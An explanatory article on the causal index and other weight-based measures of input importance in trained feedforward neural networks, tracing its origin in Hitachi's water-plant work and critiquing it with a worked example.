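# The causal index and related measures of input importance in trained neural networks

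## Trained networks, input influence and extracted rules

The causal index measures how strongly, and in which direction, one input of a trained neural network influences one of its outputs. It is a sum of products of the network's connection weights. Engineers at the Japanese company Hitachi devised it around 1990 to get readable rules from networks trained on plant records. Many other measures of input importance now exist, some also based on the weights and others on the network's behaviour when its inputs change.

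An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. Training adjusts those constants, using examples with known outcomes, until the function's predictions are close to the outcomes. In a feedforward network, numbers pass only from the inputs towards the outputs. Boger, Kuflik and colleagues (2000), in *Information Filtering and Automatic Keyword Identification by Artificial Neural Networks*, describe the most common form as fully connected, with a single "hidden" layer of units between the inputs and the outputs.

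### Notation and an example network

Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result through a fixed curve, its activation function. Each output unit does the same with the values of the hidden units. In symbols:

h_j = g(b_j + Σ_i w_ji x_i)

y_k = f(c_k + Σ_j v_kj h_j)

Here x_i is input i, h_j is the value of hidden unit j, and y_k is output k. The weight w_ji connects input i to hidden unit j, and v_kj connects hidden unit j to output k, so the receiving unit comes first in the subscript. The biases are b_j and c_k, and the activation functions are g and f.

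Two common activation functions are S-shaped. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from −1 to 1. Both are steep around zero and almost flat far from it. An output unit may also use a sigmoid, typically when the output represents a class, or leave the weighted sum unchanged when the output represents a quantity.

Backpropagation, the usual training procedure, works backwards from the prediction error to find how the error would change with each weight, then shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many passes over the data, the weights are fixed, and the causal index describes the resulting network.

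The example network is small enough to work through by hand. It has three inputs, two tanh hidden units and one output that is a plain weighted sum. All its biases are zero, and its weights are invented for illustration.

| Hidden unit | From x1 | From x2 | From x3 | To y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | w_11 = 2 | w_12 = 1 | w_13 = 0.5 | v_11 = 1 |
| h2 | w_21 = 2 | w_22 = −1 | w_23 = −0.5 | v_12 = −1 |

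The hidden units are h1 = tanh(2x1 + x2 + 0.5x3) and h2 = tanh(2x1 − x2 − 0.5x3), and the output is y = h1 − h2. When all three inputs are 1, the weighted sums are 3.5 and 0.5, the hidden units take the values 0.998 and 0.462, and the output is 0.536.

### Why a network with visible weights is still a black box

All the weights of a trained network can be inspected, but they are hard to interpret. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) notes that networks had become known in ecology as a "black box" because people believed that they give little insight into what each input contributes to a prediction. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) attributes the difficulty to the number of connections over which training spreads what the network has learned. Boger and his co-authors, for instance, trained a network on e-mail messages with 425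 inputs, one for each word stem. With ten hidden units, such a network would have 4,250 weights between the inputs and the hidden units alone.

Size is only one reason a trained network is hard to interpret. A weight has no fixed effect, because the activation function is nonlinear. In a unit that computes tanh(2x), the weight is always 2, but raising x from 0 to 1 increases the unit's value by 0.96, while raising x from 2 to 3 increases it by less than 0.001. In the second case the unit is saturated, meaning that it is on the flat part of its curve. Hidden units also do not have to correspond to anything an expert could name. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, point out that networks learn distributed representations, in which many hidden units together encode one concept and each unit helps encode many concepts.

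In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022) studied COMPAS, a proprietary algorithm that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. They had access only to its predictions, so measures computed from a model's weights cannot be used in their setting. The causal index is one such measure, and is meant for networks whose weights are available but hard to interpret.

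### Three meanings of importance

"Which inputs matter?" sounds like one question about a model. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, find at least three in it, and credit the distinction to the statisticians Jiang and Owen:

- How much does the output move when the input moves?
- How much accuracy does the model lose without the input?
- Would a change in the input, made in the world, change the real outcome?

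Mase and colleagues call these "distinct issues" and point out that the first question concerns a function on a computer, so anyone can change an input, rerun the function and record the difference. Answering questions about the real outcome usually requires data from the world. The first question is also worth asking for its own sake, because an algorithm may depend heavily on a predictor that has no causal effect, and someone checking a loan decision would want to know that.

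*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines what makes an input irrelevant under each of the three meanings. For the output's movement, input j is irrelevant if some function of the other inputs alone gives the same output everywhere. A weaker, local version requires only that the derivative ∂f/∂x_j be zero at the point in question. For accuracy, input j is irrelevant if the lowest expected error that a class of models can reach is the same with and without it. For causation, input j is irrelevant if the outcome has the same distribution whatever value an intervention gives that input.

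One of their examples shows how easily the first two come apart. Let x2 always equal x1 in the data, and let the model be f = ½x1 + ½x2. The model depends on both inputs: f(0, 0) is 0 and f(2, 0) is 1. But a model that has only x2 predicts just as well, and so does a model that has only x1. By the first meaning both inputs matter, and by the second neither does. (The point (2, 0), on which the first verdict rests, never occurs in the data.)

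The same thing happened in their simulations, which had 18 inputs, six of them deliberately structured. In one design, the six formed pairs of nearly identical inputs, and the true formula used both inputs in each pair. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up the slopes of the function along a line between two input points, gave these six inputs high scores. Leaving out one input at a time and comparing the best achievable predictions gave little importance to any of them. Neither result is an error, but a user who mistook one ranking for the other would either keep inputs that the model could do without or conclude that the inputs driving the output are irrelevant.

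An input can be important in the other two senses, by moving a model's output and improving its accuracy, without causing the outcome. In an example from Zhao and Hastie, the hours that students spend studying determine their grades. If a teacher builds a model to estimate hours from grades, the grade moves the output and improves accuracy, but raising a student's grade would not change how long the student had studied. Hidden common causes can produce a similar mismatch. An input can also cause the outcome without improving the prediction. If X affects Y only through M, then X is a cause of Y but adds nothing to the prediction of a model that already has M.

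The literature has several names for the first two meanings. *Rule of Thumb*, a 2026 paper on explaining AI systems, describes "sensitivity analysis", which perturbs inputs, and "ablation studies", which remove them, and uses ablation to explain single predictions. Boger and colleagues cover both meanings in one paper. They compute the causal index to estimate the size and sign of each input's influence, and they describe a separate ranking of inputs by relevance to predictive accuracy, which a modeller can use to decide what to discard before retraining. The causal index measures importance in the first sense. Its calculation uses only the weights of the finished network, so it doesn't depend on the prediction error and, despite its name, involves no intervention in the world.

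### Extracted rules and their quality

An engineer or a doctor may prefer explicit rules to a numerical ranking of input importance. Rule extraction derives if-then rules from a trained network. For true-or-false inputs, a rule might be "IF x1 AND NOT x2 AND x5 THEN class 1". For continuous inputs, the conditions are ranges such as x1 ≤ 3, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that most methods must first divide these inputs into categories. Other rules require at least m out of n conditions, compare weighted sums of inputs with a threshold, or use words such as "high" and "low". Zhou traces the field to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant built expert systems with a neural network as the knowledge base and needed a way to explain their inferences. By 2023, El Mekkaoui and colleagues had counted 81 distinct methods, all but three of which aim to describe the whole network rather than a single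 decision.

Most extracted rules are approximate, and they can be judged against either the network or the true answers. Fidelity is the share of test cases in which the rules give the same answer as the network, and accuracy is the share in which they give the true answer. Suppose that a network sorts 100 test cases into two classes and gets 90 right, and that a set of rules agrees with the network on 92 of them. The rules' fidelity is 92 per cent, but their accuracy depends on which eight cases they disagree on. If the network gets six of those cases wrong and two right, the rules correct six errors and add two, so their accuracy is 94 per cent, compared with the network's 90. If the network gets all eight right, the rules' accuracy is only 82 per cent, although their fidelity is still 92 per cent.

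The better set of rules also illustrates what Zhou calls the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Revising those rules to match the network on every case would raise fidelity to 100 per cent but lower accuracy to 90, because the rules would copy all ten of the network's mistakes. The dilemma also arises in practice. Zhou cites several studies in which extracted rules generalised better than their network, and an algorithm of his own that gave high fidelity with moderate accuracy in one configuration and moderate fidelity with high accuracy in another. He concludes that researchers had confused two aims, and that those who want a good, readable predictor should ignore fidelity, while those who want to understand how the network works should ignore accuracy.

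That separation is right for scoring rules, but it does not quite fit a user who reads the rules to learn about the process behind the data. An engineer studying a plant needs the rules to describe the network and the network to describe the plant. The rules fail to describe the network when fidelity is low, and the network fails to describe the plant when it is inaccurate, so an engineer who sees only one of the two figures cannot tell which problem has occurred.

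Comprehensibility is harder to measure. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, defines it as how easily people can inspect and understand a model. According to Zhou, researchers usually measure it by counting the rules and the conditions in each. This is a rough substitute, since a short rule may still combine conditions that make no sense to an expert, but it allows comparisons. Craven found that where networks predicted better than ordinary decision trees, the trees he extracted from the networks were also more accurate than trees of similar complexity learned directly from the data. That is a good reason to train a network first, even when the final product is a set of rules.

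### How far a method looks inside the network

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed classifying extraction methods by their use of the network's internals. Most later surveys follow this classification.

Pedagogical methods use only a network's inputs and outputs. One of them, Craven's Trepan algorithm, runs inputs through the network and grows a decision tree that approximates the outputs. Because Trepan does not use the weights, it works on any learned model.

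Decompositional methods extract rules from each hidden and output unit separately. They look for combinations of incoming signals that switch the unit on, write a rule for each one, and then merge the rules until only inputs and outputs remain. The search grows quickly, since a unit with n binary inputs has up to 2^n combinations, more than a million for 20 inputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that the approach treats every hidden unit as an on-off switch that stands for a meaningful concept. If concepts are spread over groups of units, a rule about one unit may not have a sensible interpretation.

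Eclectic methods lie between decompositional and pedagogical ones. They examine the internals of the network, but their rules connect inputs directly to outputs. El Mekkaoui and her co-authors put the causal index in this class. They also list it as post-hoc, meaning that it applies after training and requires no particular training method. Calling the index eclectic is reasonable because it needs the weights, which rules out the pedagogical class, but it traces an input's influence through the hidden units without interpreting them, which avoids the assumption that causes problems for decompositional methods. The index gives a single signed number for each pair of input and output. Getting a rule such as "IF x2 is large THEN the output is large" takes a further step, which turns the sign and size of that number into a condition and a conclusion.

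## The causal index: adding up weight products along paths

The causal index came out of a problem at water purification plants. River and lake water carries particles too fine to settle, so operators add a flocculant, a chemical that makes the particles clump and sink. The right dose changes with the weather and the season, and experienced operators judged it partly from memory of similar days.

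*Plant operation support system*, a patent by Enbutsu, Baba and colleagues that Hitachi filed in 1991, describes two existing ways of supporting that judgement. Expert systems applied rules that engineers had collected from operators. They could show their reasons, but collecting and maintaining the rules took a lot of work. Neural networks needed only the plant's records, but they produced a dose without a reason, so operators hesitated to trust it.

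Kenji Baba, Ichiro Enbutsu and Mikio Yoda, engineers at Hitachi, looked in the network's weights for the reasons behind its outputs. Boger and colleagues credit the causal index to a paper the three presented at a conference in San Diego in 1990. The patent family began earlier, with Japanese applications dated 13 March and 27 July 1989, according to Global Patent Index's bibliographic record for *Supporting method and system for process control* (1998).

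### The first networks and the first formulas

The simplest network in *Supporting method and system for process operation* (Baba, Enbutsu and colleagues, 1996) had five inputs: the temperature, turbidity (cloudiness), alkalinity, pH and flow rate of the raw water. It had three hidden units and one output, the flocculant dose. The engineers trained it on ten days of successful treatment from one year, then compared its doses with the recorded doses for the other 355 days. The average error was about 20 per cent. Adding the readings from five hours earlier reduced it to 17 per cent, and adding the changes over those five hours reduced it to 12 per cent. With separate networks for clear and turbid water, it fell to 7 per cent. A multiple regression on the whole year's records had an error of about 14 per cent.

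These predictions are respectable for so little data, but they are weak evidence about the weights. The five-input network has 18 weights, and the network with 15 inputs and seven hidden units has 112. Ten training days are too few to determine that many weights, so many different sets would fit the ten doses equally well, and those sets could imply different influences for an input such as alkalinity. The networks also learned from doses that operators had chosen, so the weights reflect the operators' practice on good days and only indirectly the chemistry of the water.

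Baba and his co-authors reasoned that larger weights give an input a stronger influence on the output, but that no single weight determines this influence, because the input acts through two layers of weights. They therefore multiplied the weights along each path from the input through a hidden unit to the output, and added up the products.

Their patent has two versions of this sum. The first, the "causality index", seems to add the absolute values of the path products:

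I_ki = Σ_j |v_kj w_ji|

A separate quantity Q, the sign of the path product, gives the direction of the relationship. The engineers infer a negative relationship when I_ki is above a threshold and Q is negative, which makes sense only if I_ki is never negative. But an input has one path through each hidden unit, so Q has a clear value only if all the path products have the same sign. The second version, from a design for a sewage plant, avoids this problem by keeping the signs inside the sum. The design uses the sum as the degree of certainty of a fuzzy rule, a rule with words such as "large". Boger and colleagues call this signed sum the causal index, and it is the same sum as the connection weights that Olden and colleagues tested in ecology.

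*Supporting method and system for process operation* (Baba, Enbutsu and colleagues, 1999), a US patent from the same family, describes what the computer does with the result. If the index of an input exceeds a reference value, the computer asks the operator whether the relationship is real. Confirmed relationships go into a knowledge base, which the expert system then uses. Rejected relationships go into a store of "candidate knowledge", as do those below the reference value, unless the system discards them. If the events behind a candidate keep recurring, the computer asks again. In an automatic variant, every relationship above the reference value goes straight into the knowledge base. The version with an operator is much safer, because ten days of data determine the weights only loosely.

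### From the exact derivative to the index

The signed sum is closely related to the derivative of the output with respect to the input. Let U_j be the weighted sum that enters hidden unit j, including the bias, and let U_k be the one that enters output unit k. A small increase d in input x_i then passes through the network in four steps:

1. U_j changes by w_ji d.
2. h_j changes by g′(U_j) w_ji d. The factor g′(U_j) is the slope of the hidden unit, the derivative of its activation function at its current input.
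3. U_k changes by the total over all hidden units, Σ_j v_kj g′(U_j) w_ji d.
4. y_k changes by f′(U_k) times that total.

Dividing by d gives the exact derivative:

∂y_k/∂x_i = f′(U_k) Σ_j v_kj g′(U_j) w_ji

Enbutsu and his co-authors start from this derivative, path by path, and define the causal index as the sum over all paths with the slopes included. They add that one may regard the slopes as fixed and leave them out. What remains is the form in common use:

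C_ki = Σ_j v_kj w_ji

Unlike the weights, the slopes change with every input, because they depend on U_j and U_k. A sigmoid unit with value h has slope h(1 − h), which is at most 0.25, and a tanh unit has slope 1 − h², which is at most 1. Both slopes approach zero as the unit saturates.

Leaving out f′(U_k) does little harm. For a given output and data point, it is the same positive number for every input, so it affects neither the order of the inputs nor their signs. Leaving out g′(U_j) can do more harm, because it differs from one hidden unit to the next. Some accounts of the index move g′(U_j) in front of the sum over j, next to f′(U_k), which is correct only if all the hidden units are equally steep. If their common slope is s, the derivative becomes f′(U_k) s C_ki, which is proportional to the index.

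Hidden units are equally steep if they are linear, and nearly so if all their weighted sums are close to zero. Otherwise, steeper units pass on more of a change than flatter ones, but the index counts both in full. When all three inputs of the example network are 1, its hidden units have slopes of 0.004 and 0.786, so one is about 200 times as steep as the other.

The index does not include the biases, although they help determine which units saturate. For example, a hidden unit that computes tanh(5 + x) has a slope below 0.0002 at x = 0. Its output is practically constant near that point, but its path product still counts in full.

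The sum extends to networks with several hidden layers. If W is the matrix of weights w_ji, with one row for each hidden unit, and V is the matrix of weights v_kj, with one row for each output, then the entries of the product VW are the network's causal indices. With two hidden layers, the product is V W₂ W₁, where W₁ and W₂ hold the weights into the first and second hidden layers, and each entry adds up the weight products along all paths through both layers. Two hidden layers of ten units each give 100 paths between one input and one output. The exact derivative has a matrix of slopes after each weight matrix, so the assumption of equal steepness has to hold in every hidden layer.

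### Reading the sign and the size

A positive index suggests that raising the input raises the output, and a negative index suggests that raising the input lowers the output. A larger absolute value suggests a stronger influence. Boger and colleagues took an index near zero to mean that the input does not help distinguish the classes. They ignored indices with absolute values below 0.1 because they had added a little random noise to their inputs and thought it could produce small spurious indices.

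The sign of the causal index is completely reliable when all the path products between an input and an output have the same sign. Sigmoid and tanh curves rise everywhere, so their slopes are never negative. Raising the input therefore raises the output at every data point if the products are all positive, and lowers it if they are all negative, however unequal the slopes are. When the signs are mixed, the index gives only the direction that would result if all hidden units were equally steep.

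The size of the causal index depends on the units of the input. If a modeller changes a temperature input from degrees to tenths of a degree, its values become ten times larger. The weights on that input must then be one tenth as large to produce the same outputs, so the index also falls to a tenth, even though the influence of temperature has not changed. Comparing the raw indices of a temperature and a flow rate therefore makes little sense unless both inputs are on a common scale.

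Baba and colleagues recommend scaling the inputs to lie between 0 and 1. If each input's recorded minimum becomes 0 and its maximum 1, the index refers to a change across the whole recorded range. This is a reasonable basis for comparison, but a single extreme value can change the index greatly. If turbidity usually stays between 0 and 20 milligrams per litre and one storm pushes it to 200, the same response to turbidity gets an index ten times larger after scaling. Other codings also affect what the index refers to. In their e-mail study, Boger and colleagues coded the absence of a word as −1 and its presence as +1, so the index, which refers to a one-unit change, covers only half the step from absence to presence.

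A further complication arises in networks that choose among several classes with a softmax output. Such a network calculates a score z_k for each class and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_l e^(z_l)

Adding the same amount to every class's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Adding the same number to all the weights from a given hidden unit to the classes therefore does not change the network's predictions, but it shifts an input's causal indices for all the classes by a common amount. An index of 3 for one class has no meaning on its own, because an equivalent network could have 13 or −7 in its place.

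Suppose that the hidden slopes are all 1, that an input has the indices 3, 5 and 1 for the classes A, B and C, and that the current probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The index for A is positive, yet raising the input makes A less likely, because the score of B, the most probable class, rises faster. The probability of A changes at a rate equal to that probability times the difference between A's index and the probability-weighted average index, which is 0.2 × (3 − 4.2) = −0.24. The shift changes the indices but not the differences between classes. The difference between A and B, 3 − 5 = −2, is the rate at which the logarithm of p_A/p_B changes, and it is the same in every equivalent network.

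### The example network

In the example network, the weights from h1 and h2 to the output are 1 and −1. The causal indices are:

- x1: 1 × 2 + (−1) × 2 = 0
- x2: 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2
- x3: 1 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 1

When all inputs are zero, both hidden units have a slope of 1, and the indices equal the true slopes of the output. A user would conclude that x2 matters most, x3 matters half as much, and x1 does not matter.

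Part of the conclusion about x2 and x3 holds for all inputs. All their path products are positive, so raising either one always raises the output. The weights of x3 are half those of x2 on both hidden units, so the output's slope with respect to x3 is always half its slope with respect to x2. The conclusion about x1 is wrong for almost all inputs. The table shows the output and its true slopes for different values of x1, with x2 at 0.5 and x3 at 0.

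| x1 | y | Slope for x1 | Slope for x2 | Slope for x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| −0.5 | 0.44 | 1.21 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 1.57 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | −1.21 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.31 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Causal index | | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The output is 0.92 when x1 is 0 and 0.08 when x1 is 1 or −1. If every output above 0.5 counted as "yes", x1 would determine the answer in these cases even though its index is zero.

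Cancellation and saturation together cause this failure. The path products of x1 are 2 and −2, which sum to zero. This is correct at x1 = 0, where a small increase in x1 raises h1 and h2 equally and leaves their difference unchanged. As x1 moves away from zero, one hidden unit saturates before the other, so their contributions no longer cancel, but the index is still zero.

No single signed number can describe how x1 affects the output. When x2 is 0.5, raising x1 from −1 to 0 raises the output, and raising it further lowers the output. Both directions reverse when x2 is −0.5. An index of zero is defensible as a summary of the overall direction of x1's effect, but it is a bad measure of whether x1 matters. Any input that works best in the middle of its range can be mistaken for unimportant in the same way.

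Saturation also causes errors without any cancellation. When x1 is 2 and the other inputs are as in the table, the true slope for x2 is 0.004, so its index of 2 is nearly 500 times too large. The index has the right sign, but x2 has almost no effect at this point.

The absolute version in the first Hitachi patent gives 4 for x1, 2 for x2 and 1 for x3, which puts x1 first. But it can also give a high score to an input that has no effect. If both hidden units computed tanh(2x1), the output h1 − h2 would be zero for every value of x1, yet the absolute sum would still be 4. The signed sum would be 0, as it is in the example network, so a signed index of zero can belong to an input that never affects the output or to one that determines it.

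Together, both sums give the total of the positive path products and the total of the negative ones. For tanh hidden units and a linear output, the true slope lies between these two totals, because the derivative multiplies each path product by a factor between 0 and 1. The range is −2 to 2 for x1, 0 to 2 for x2 and 0 to 1 for x3. If the range extends far on both sides of zero, the signed index may be hiding an influence.

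Baba and colleagues suggest simplifying a network by deleting connections where the index is below the reference value. Input x1 would be the last removed if the index used the absolute sum but the first if it used the signed sum, and the network without x1 would give 0.92 in every row of the table.

### What the operator saw

Enbutsu and colleagues describe two kinds of display. One shows the operator a recommended dose and the reasons for it in ordinary language. Each reason comes from the sign and size of one index and has the form "if this measurement is high, the dose increases" (or decreases).

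The other display addresses the problem that a plant produces more measurements than anyone can watch. Whenever new data arrive, the computer works out the current slopes of the units and includes them in calculating the index. It selects the inputs whose index exceeds a preset threshold in absolute value and shows them in order of importance, as trend curves or histograms. A diagram of the network shades each input unit according to its index, and short phrases such as "higher than usual" describe the current readings.

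Including the slopes removes the error of treating them as equal. Suppose this display used the example network and a threshold of 0.25. At x1 = 1 in the table, the operator would see only x1, which the simpler index ignores. At x1 = 0, the operator would see x2 and x3 but not x1, although moving x1 by one unit in either direction would cut the output by nine tenths. A slope describes only small changes around the current state, so an operator about to make a large change needs more information. Averaging the slopes over many data points can give a more general picture. The version without slopes gives one ranking for all conditions, which is convenient for writing rules but can also make the ranking very wrong.

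### Training with a penalty on the indices

The engineers also changed the training itself. Ordinary backpropagation reduces only the prediction error, so, Enbutsu and colleagues argue, a trained network may contain relationships that have no real effect on the output, especially when some inputs depend on others. The result also varies with the random weights at the start. Their remedy, "causality selecting" backpropagation, adds a penalty on the squared causal indices. In essence, training minimises

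E_k = (squared prediction error of output k) + ε Σ_i C_ki²

The constant ε sets the strength of the penalty, and at ε = 0 the method is ordinary backpropagation. On the flocculant data, predictions were most accurate with ε between 0.00001 and 0.00002. The method is based on the assumption that a network with as few relationships as possible represents the necessary ones more precisely.

The mathematics of the penalty only partly supports this. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, and their indices must add up to 4 for the network to predict well. Without a penalty, training might end with indices of 7 and −3, and the operator would read that two identical measurements push the dose in opposite directions. The penalty discourages this, since 7² + (−3)² is 58. But the penalty is smallest when both indices are 2, which gives 8, compared with 16 for indices of 4 and 0. A penalty on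 squares therefore spreads the influence across both inputs instead of selecting one. With a display threshold of 3, the operator would then see neither measurement.

If the index leaves out the slopes, the penalty also misses inputs whose path products cancel. In the example network, x1's index is already zero, so x1 adds nothing to the sum of squares and the penalty would not weaken its effect. The accuracy result supports using the penalty to improve predictions. Enbutsu and colleagues also expect the penalty to make the displayed reasons more reliable, but they rely on the assumption and don't measure reliability.

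Their system retrains the network every day, so both the doses and the reasons for them can change. It accepts the new weights only if the average error over the last N days does not increase. N = 1 worked best for clear water in fine weather, and values of seven or more worked best for turbid water after rain.

### The defence from experience

Boger and colleagues, who applied the index about a decade after the first patents, concede that it has "no rigorous theoretical basis". They defend it because, in large models of industrial plants, it identified known relationships in the data and sometimes previously unknown ones.

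The concession goes slightly too far, because the derivation shows that the index equals the slope of the output, up to a constant factor, when the hidden units are equally steep. But nothing guarantees that a trained network comes close to that condition on the data that matter.

The defence has some merit, because a method that repeatedly finds known relationships is somewhat more credible when it indicates a new one. But this kind of experience is a poor way to detect cancellation. An engineer would notice a wrong sign on a familiar input, but would probably accept an index near zero on an unfamiliar one and drop that input. To find such errors, someone would have to vary the inputs with low indices and check whether the output changes.

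The causal index may also work unusually well in industrial plants. Operators try to keep a plant close to a steady state, so most records probably cover a narrow range of conditions, within which the slopes of the hidden units change little. If the units are also about equally steep, the network is almost linear, and the causal index is close to the coefficients of that linear formula. An ordinary regression would then find much the same signs. Storms, start-ups and faults take the inputs outside that range, which is when operators most need explanations they can trust.

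## Other importance measures computed from the weights

Researchers outside Hitachi have developed other importance measures that also combine the weights along each path. These measures treat signs, scales and slopes differently, which can reverse a ranking of inputs. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) names two as popular for neural networks: Garson's, which ignores the signs of the weights, and Olden's, which is the same as the causal index.

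### Garson's measure

G. D. Garson published his measure in the magazine *AI Expert* in April 1991, and A. T. C. Goh restated it in 1995. It treats each hidden unit as having a certain amount of influence on the output and divides that amount among the inputs, in proportion to the absolute sizes of their weights into the unit. An input's importance is the total of its shares. For a network with one output, with v_j as the weight from hidden unit j to that output:

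G_i = Σ_j |v_j| × |w_ji| / Σ_l |w_jl|

Dividing G_i by the sum of the scores of all inputs turns it into a percentage.

Dividing by the incoming weights makes sense because the value of a tanh unit always lies between −1 and 1, so the unit can change a linear output by at most 2|v_j|, however large its incoming weights are. Garson's measure divides |v_j| among the inputs and uses the incoming weights only to set each input's share. The causal index has no such limit. If all the weights into a unit become ten times larger, its path products do too, even if the unit is then saturated on most of the data. *Improved Validation Framework and R-Package for Artificial Neural Network Models* (Maier, Humphrey and colleagues, 2016) likewise notes that Garson's division dampens the effect of very large weights.

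Taking absolute values is harder to defend, because it removes the direction of an input's influence and makes opposing path products add up instead of offsetting each other. Kingston, Maier and Lambert object in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction* that an input should become less important overall if it raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another, whereas Garson's measure makes it more important.

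### Two formulas under one name

Sources disagree about what Garson's formula is. Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, give the version above, as do Maier and colleagues and *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* (2021). Kingston and colleagues instead multiply the two weights on each path first, and then divide by the total for the hidden unit:

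|w_ji v_j| / Σ_l |w_jl v_j| = |w_ji| / Σ_l |w_jl|

The output weight v_j appears in every term on the left, so it cancels. Every hidden unit then counts equally, even one with almost no connection to the output. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks* (2021), on forecasting radon levels, gives the same formula. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* (2019) also gives it, then simplifies it to the form without the output weight. *Prediction of Bonding Strength of Externally Bonded SRP Composites* (2022) starts from the simplified form. *R/NeuralNetTools_gar.R*, the source code of a ready-made function for the statistics language R, also multiplies by the output weights and divides them out two lines later.

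The two versions can give very different results. Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden units. The first unit has incoming weights of 0.9 from x1 and 0.1 from x2, and an output weight of 1. The second has incoming weights of 0.1 from x1 and 0.9 from x2, and an output weight of 9. The version that keeps the output weights assigns 18 per cent of the importance to x1 and 82 per cent to x2. The version that cancels them assigns 50 per cent to each, although x2 dominates the hidden unit with the larger output weight. In a network with several outputs, the cancelling version would rank the inputs identically for every output, because its formula contains nothing specific to an output. The R function accepts only networks with one output.

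*Prediction of thermodynamic properties of aqueous carbohydrates solution* and *Prediction of speed of sound of deep eutectic solvents*, both from 2025, print a third version of the formula, which uses the output weight without taking its absolute value. In the example network, whose output weights are 1 and −1, every input would score zero divided by zero. This may be only a misprint, but the formula as printed would give wrong percentages for any network with output weights of both signs.

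### What Garson's measure shows in the example network

In the example network, the weights from x1, x2 and x3 to each hidden unit have absolute values of 2, 1 and 0.5, which add up to 3.5. The inputs' shares of each unit's influence are therefore 2/3.5, 1/3.5 and 0.5/3.5, which give scores of 57, 29 and 14 per cent. Keeping or cancelling the output weights makes no difference here, because both have an absolute value of 1.

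Garson's measure thus ranks x1 first, while the causal index ranks it last. Garson's measure gives an input's share of the connection strength into the hidden units, and x1 has the strongest connections. The causal index gives an input's net effect on the output, which is 0 for x1 because its two path products cancel.

Garson's ranking describes this network better for most purposes, since x1 has a strong effect on the output. But Garson's scores do not depend on that effect. Like the absolute sum in the first Hitachi patent, the measure ignores signs, so it would give the same scores if h2 were identical to h1 and the output were always zero. Its percentages always add up to 100, so they cannot show that no input matters.

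The objection from Kingston and colleagues therefore holds when the hidden units are equally steep, but not for an input like x1, whose hidden units saturate at different points.

### Connection weights: the causal index renamed

Julian Olden and Donald Jackson proposed the connection weights method in *Ecological Modelling* in 2002. Its formula, Σ_j v_j w_ji, is the same as that of the causal index, which the Hitachi engineers had presented twelve years earlier. The documentation for the function *olden* on CRAN, the public archive of R packages, describes the same calculation. According to Mak and Blanning, Yoon and colleagues had also used the sum before 1998. Their relative-strength measure divides each input's sum by the total of the absolute sums of all inputs, which gives 0, 67 and 33 per cent in the example network. Evidence for or against any of these methods therefore also applies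 to the causal index, apart from the rescaling.

Olden and Jackson did add something new, a test of whether a sum is larger than chance would produce. Kingston and colleagues use a variation of it:

1. Train a network on the real data and record each path product and each input's sum.
2. Shuffle the target values among the cases, which destroys any relationship between inputs and target.
3. Train a network on the shuffled data and record the same quantities.
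4. Repeat the shuffling and training many times.
5. Call an input significant if its real sum exceeds 95 per cent of its sums from shuffled data. For a negative sum, the comparison has to use absolute values.

They then delete the inputs and hidden units that fail and start again, until everything left is significant. To try the procedure out, they generated a time series in which each value depends on three earlier ones:

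x_t = 0.3x_(t−1) − 0.6x_(t−4) − 0.5x_(t−9) + random noise

The first network had the 15 preceding values as inputs and five hidden units. With each of two training algorithms, the procedure ended with only the three correct inputs and no hidden units. The final weights were 0.27, −0.69 and −0.57 with backpropagation, and 0.31, −0.68 and −0.56 with the other algorithm.

That is a success for the test, but it is little evidence about adding up paths, because a network without hidden units is a linear formula whose coefficients are the weights. An intermediate network with all 15 inputs and two hidden units is more informative. The largest sum for any of the three real causes was −1.34, while two irrelevant inputs, the values 12 and 13 steps back, had sums of about 3.5. The network's prediction error was 0.542, slightly lower than the correct network's 0.544, so a user with only that network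 and its error would have had no warning that the ranking was wrong. Repeated testing and retraining removed the two inputs.

The test does not help with cancellation. In the example network, the sum for x1 is 0, which can never exceed 95 per cent of the sums from shuffled data, so the procedure would delete x1. The individual path products, 2 and −2, might well be significant. Checking them before deleting an input takes no extra work, because the procedure already records them.

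### Allowing for saturation

Mak and Blanning noticed that both Garson's measure and Yoon's leave out the slopes of the hidden units. They multiply each path product by the unit's average slope over the training cases, s_j:

M_i = Σ_j v_j s_j w_ji

Mak and Blanning then divide by the sum of the absolute values for all inputs, as Yoon and colleagues do. In their measure, a unit that is nearly always saturated contributes almost nothing, which corrects a weakness of the causal index. M_i is exactly the average derivative over the training cases for a linear output, but only approximates it for a sigmoid output, because Mak and Blanning leave out the output's slope, which varies from case to case.

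An average derivative can still be zero for an input that matters. In the five cases tabulated earlier for the example network, where x1 runs from −1 to 1, the two hidden units have the same average slope, so M_1 is again zero. If the data included only the cases with x1 at 0.5 and 1, the scores would be −46, 36 and 18 per cent, and x1 would rank first. The result depends on whether the data are balanced around the point where the effect of x1 reverses.

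Maier and colleagues describe another correction, due to Kingston and others, that needs no data. It passes each incoming weight through the hidden unit's activation function before multiplying, so that a weight of 20 counts hardly more than a weight of 3:

Σ_j v_j g(w_ji)

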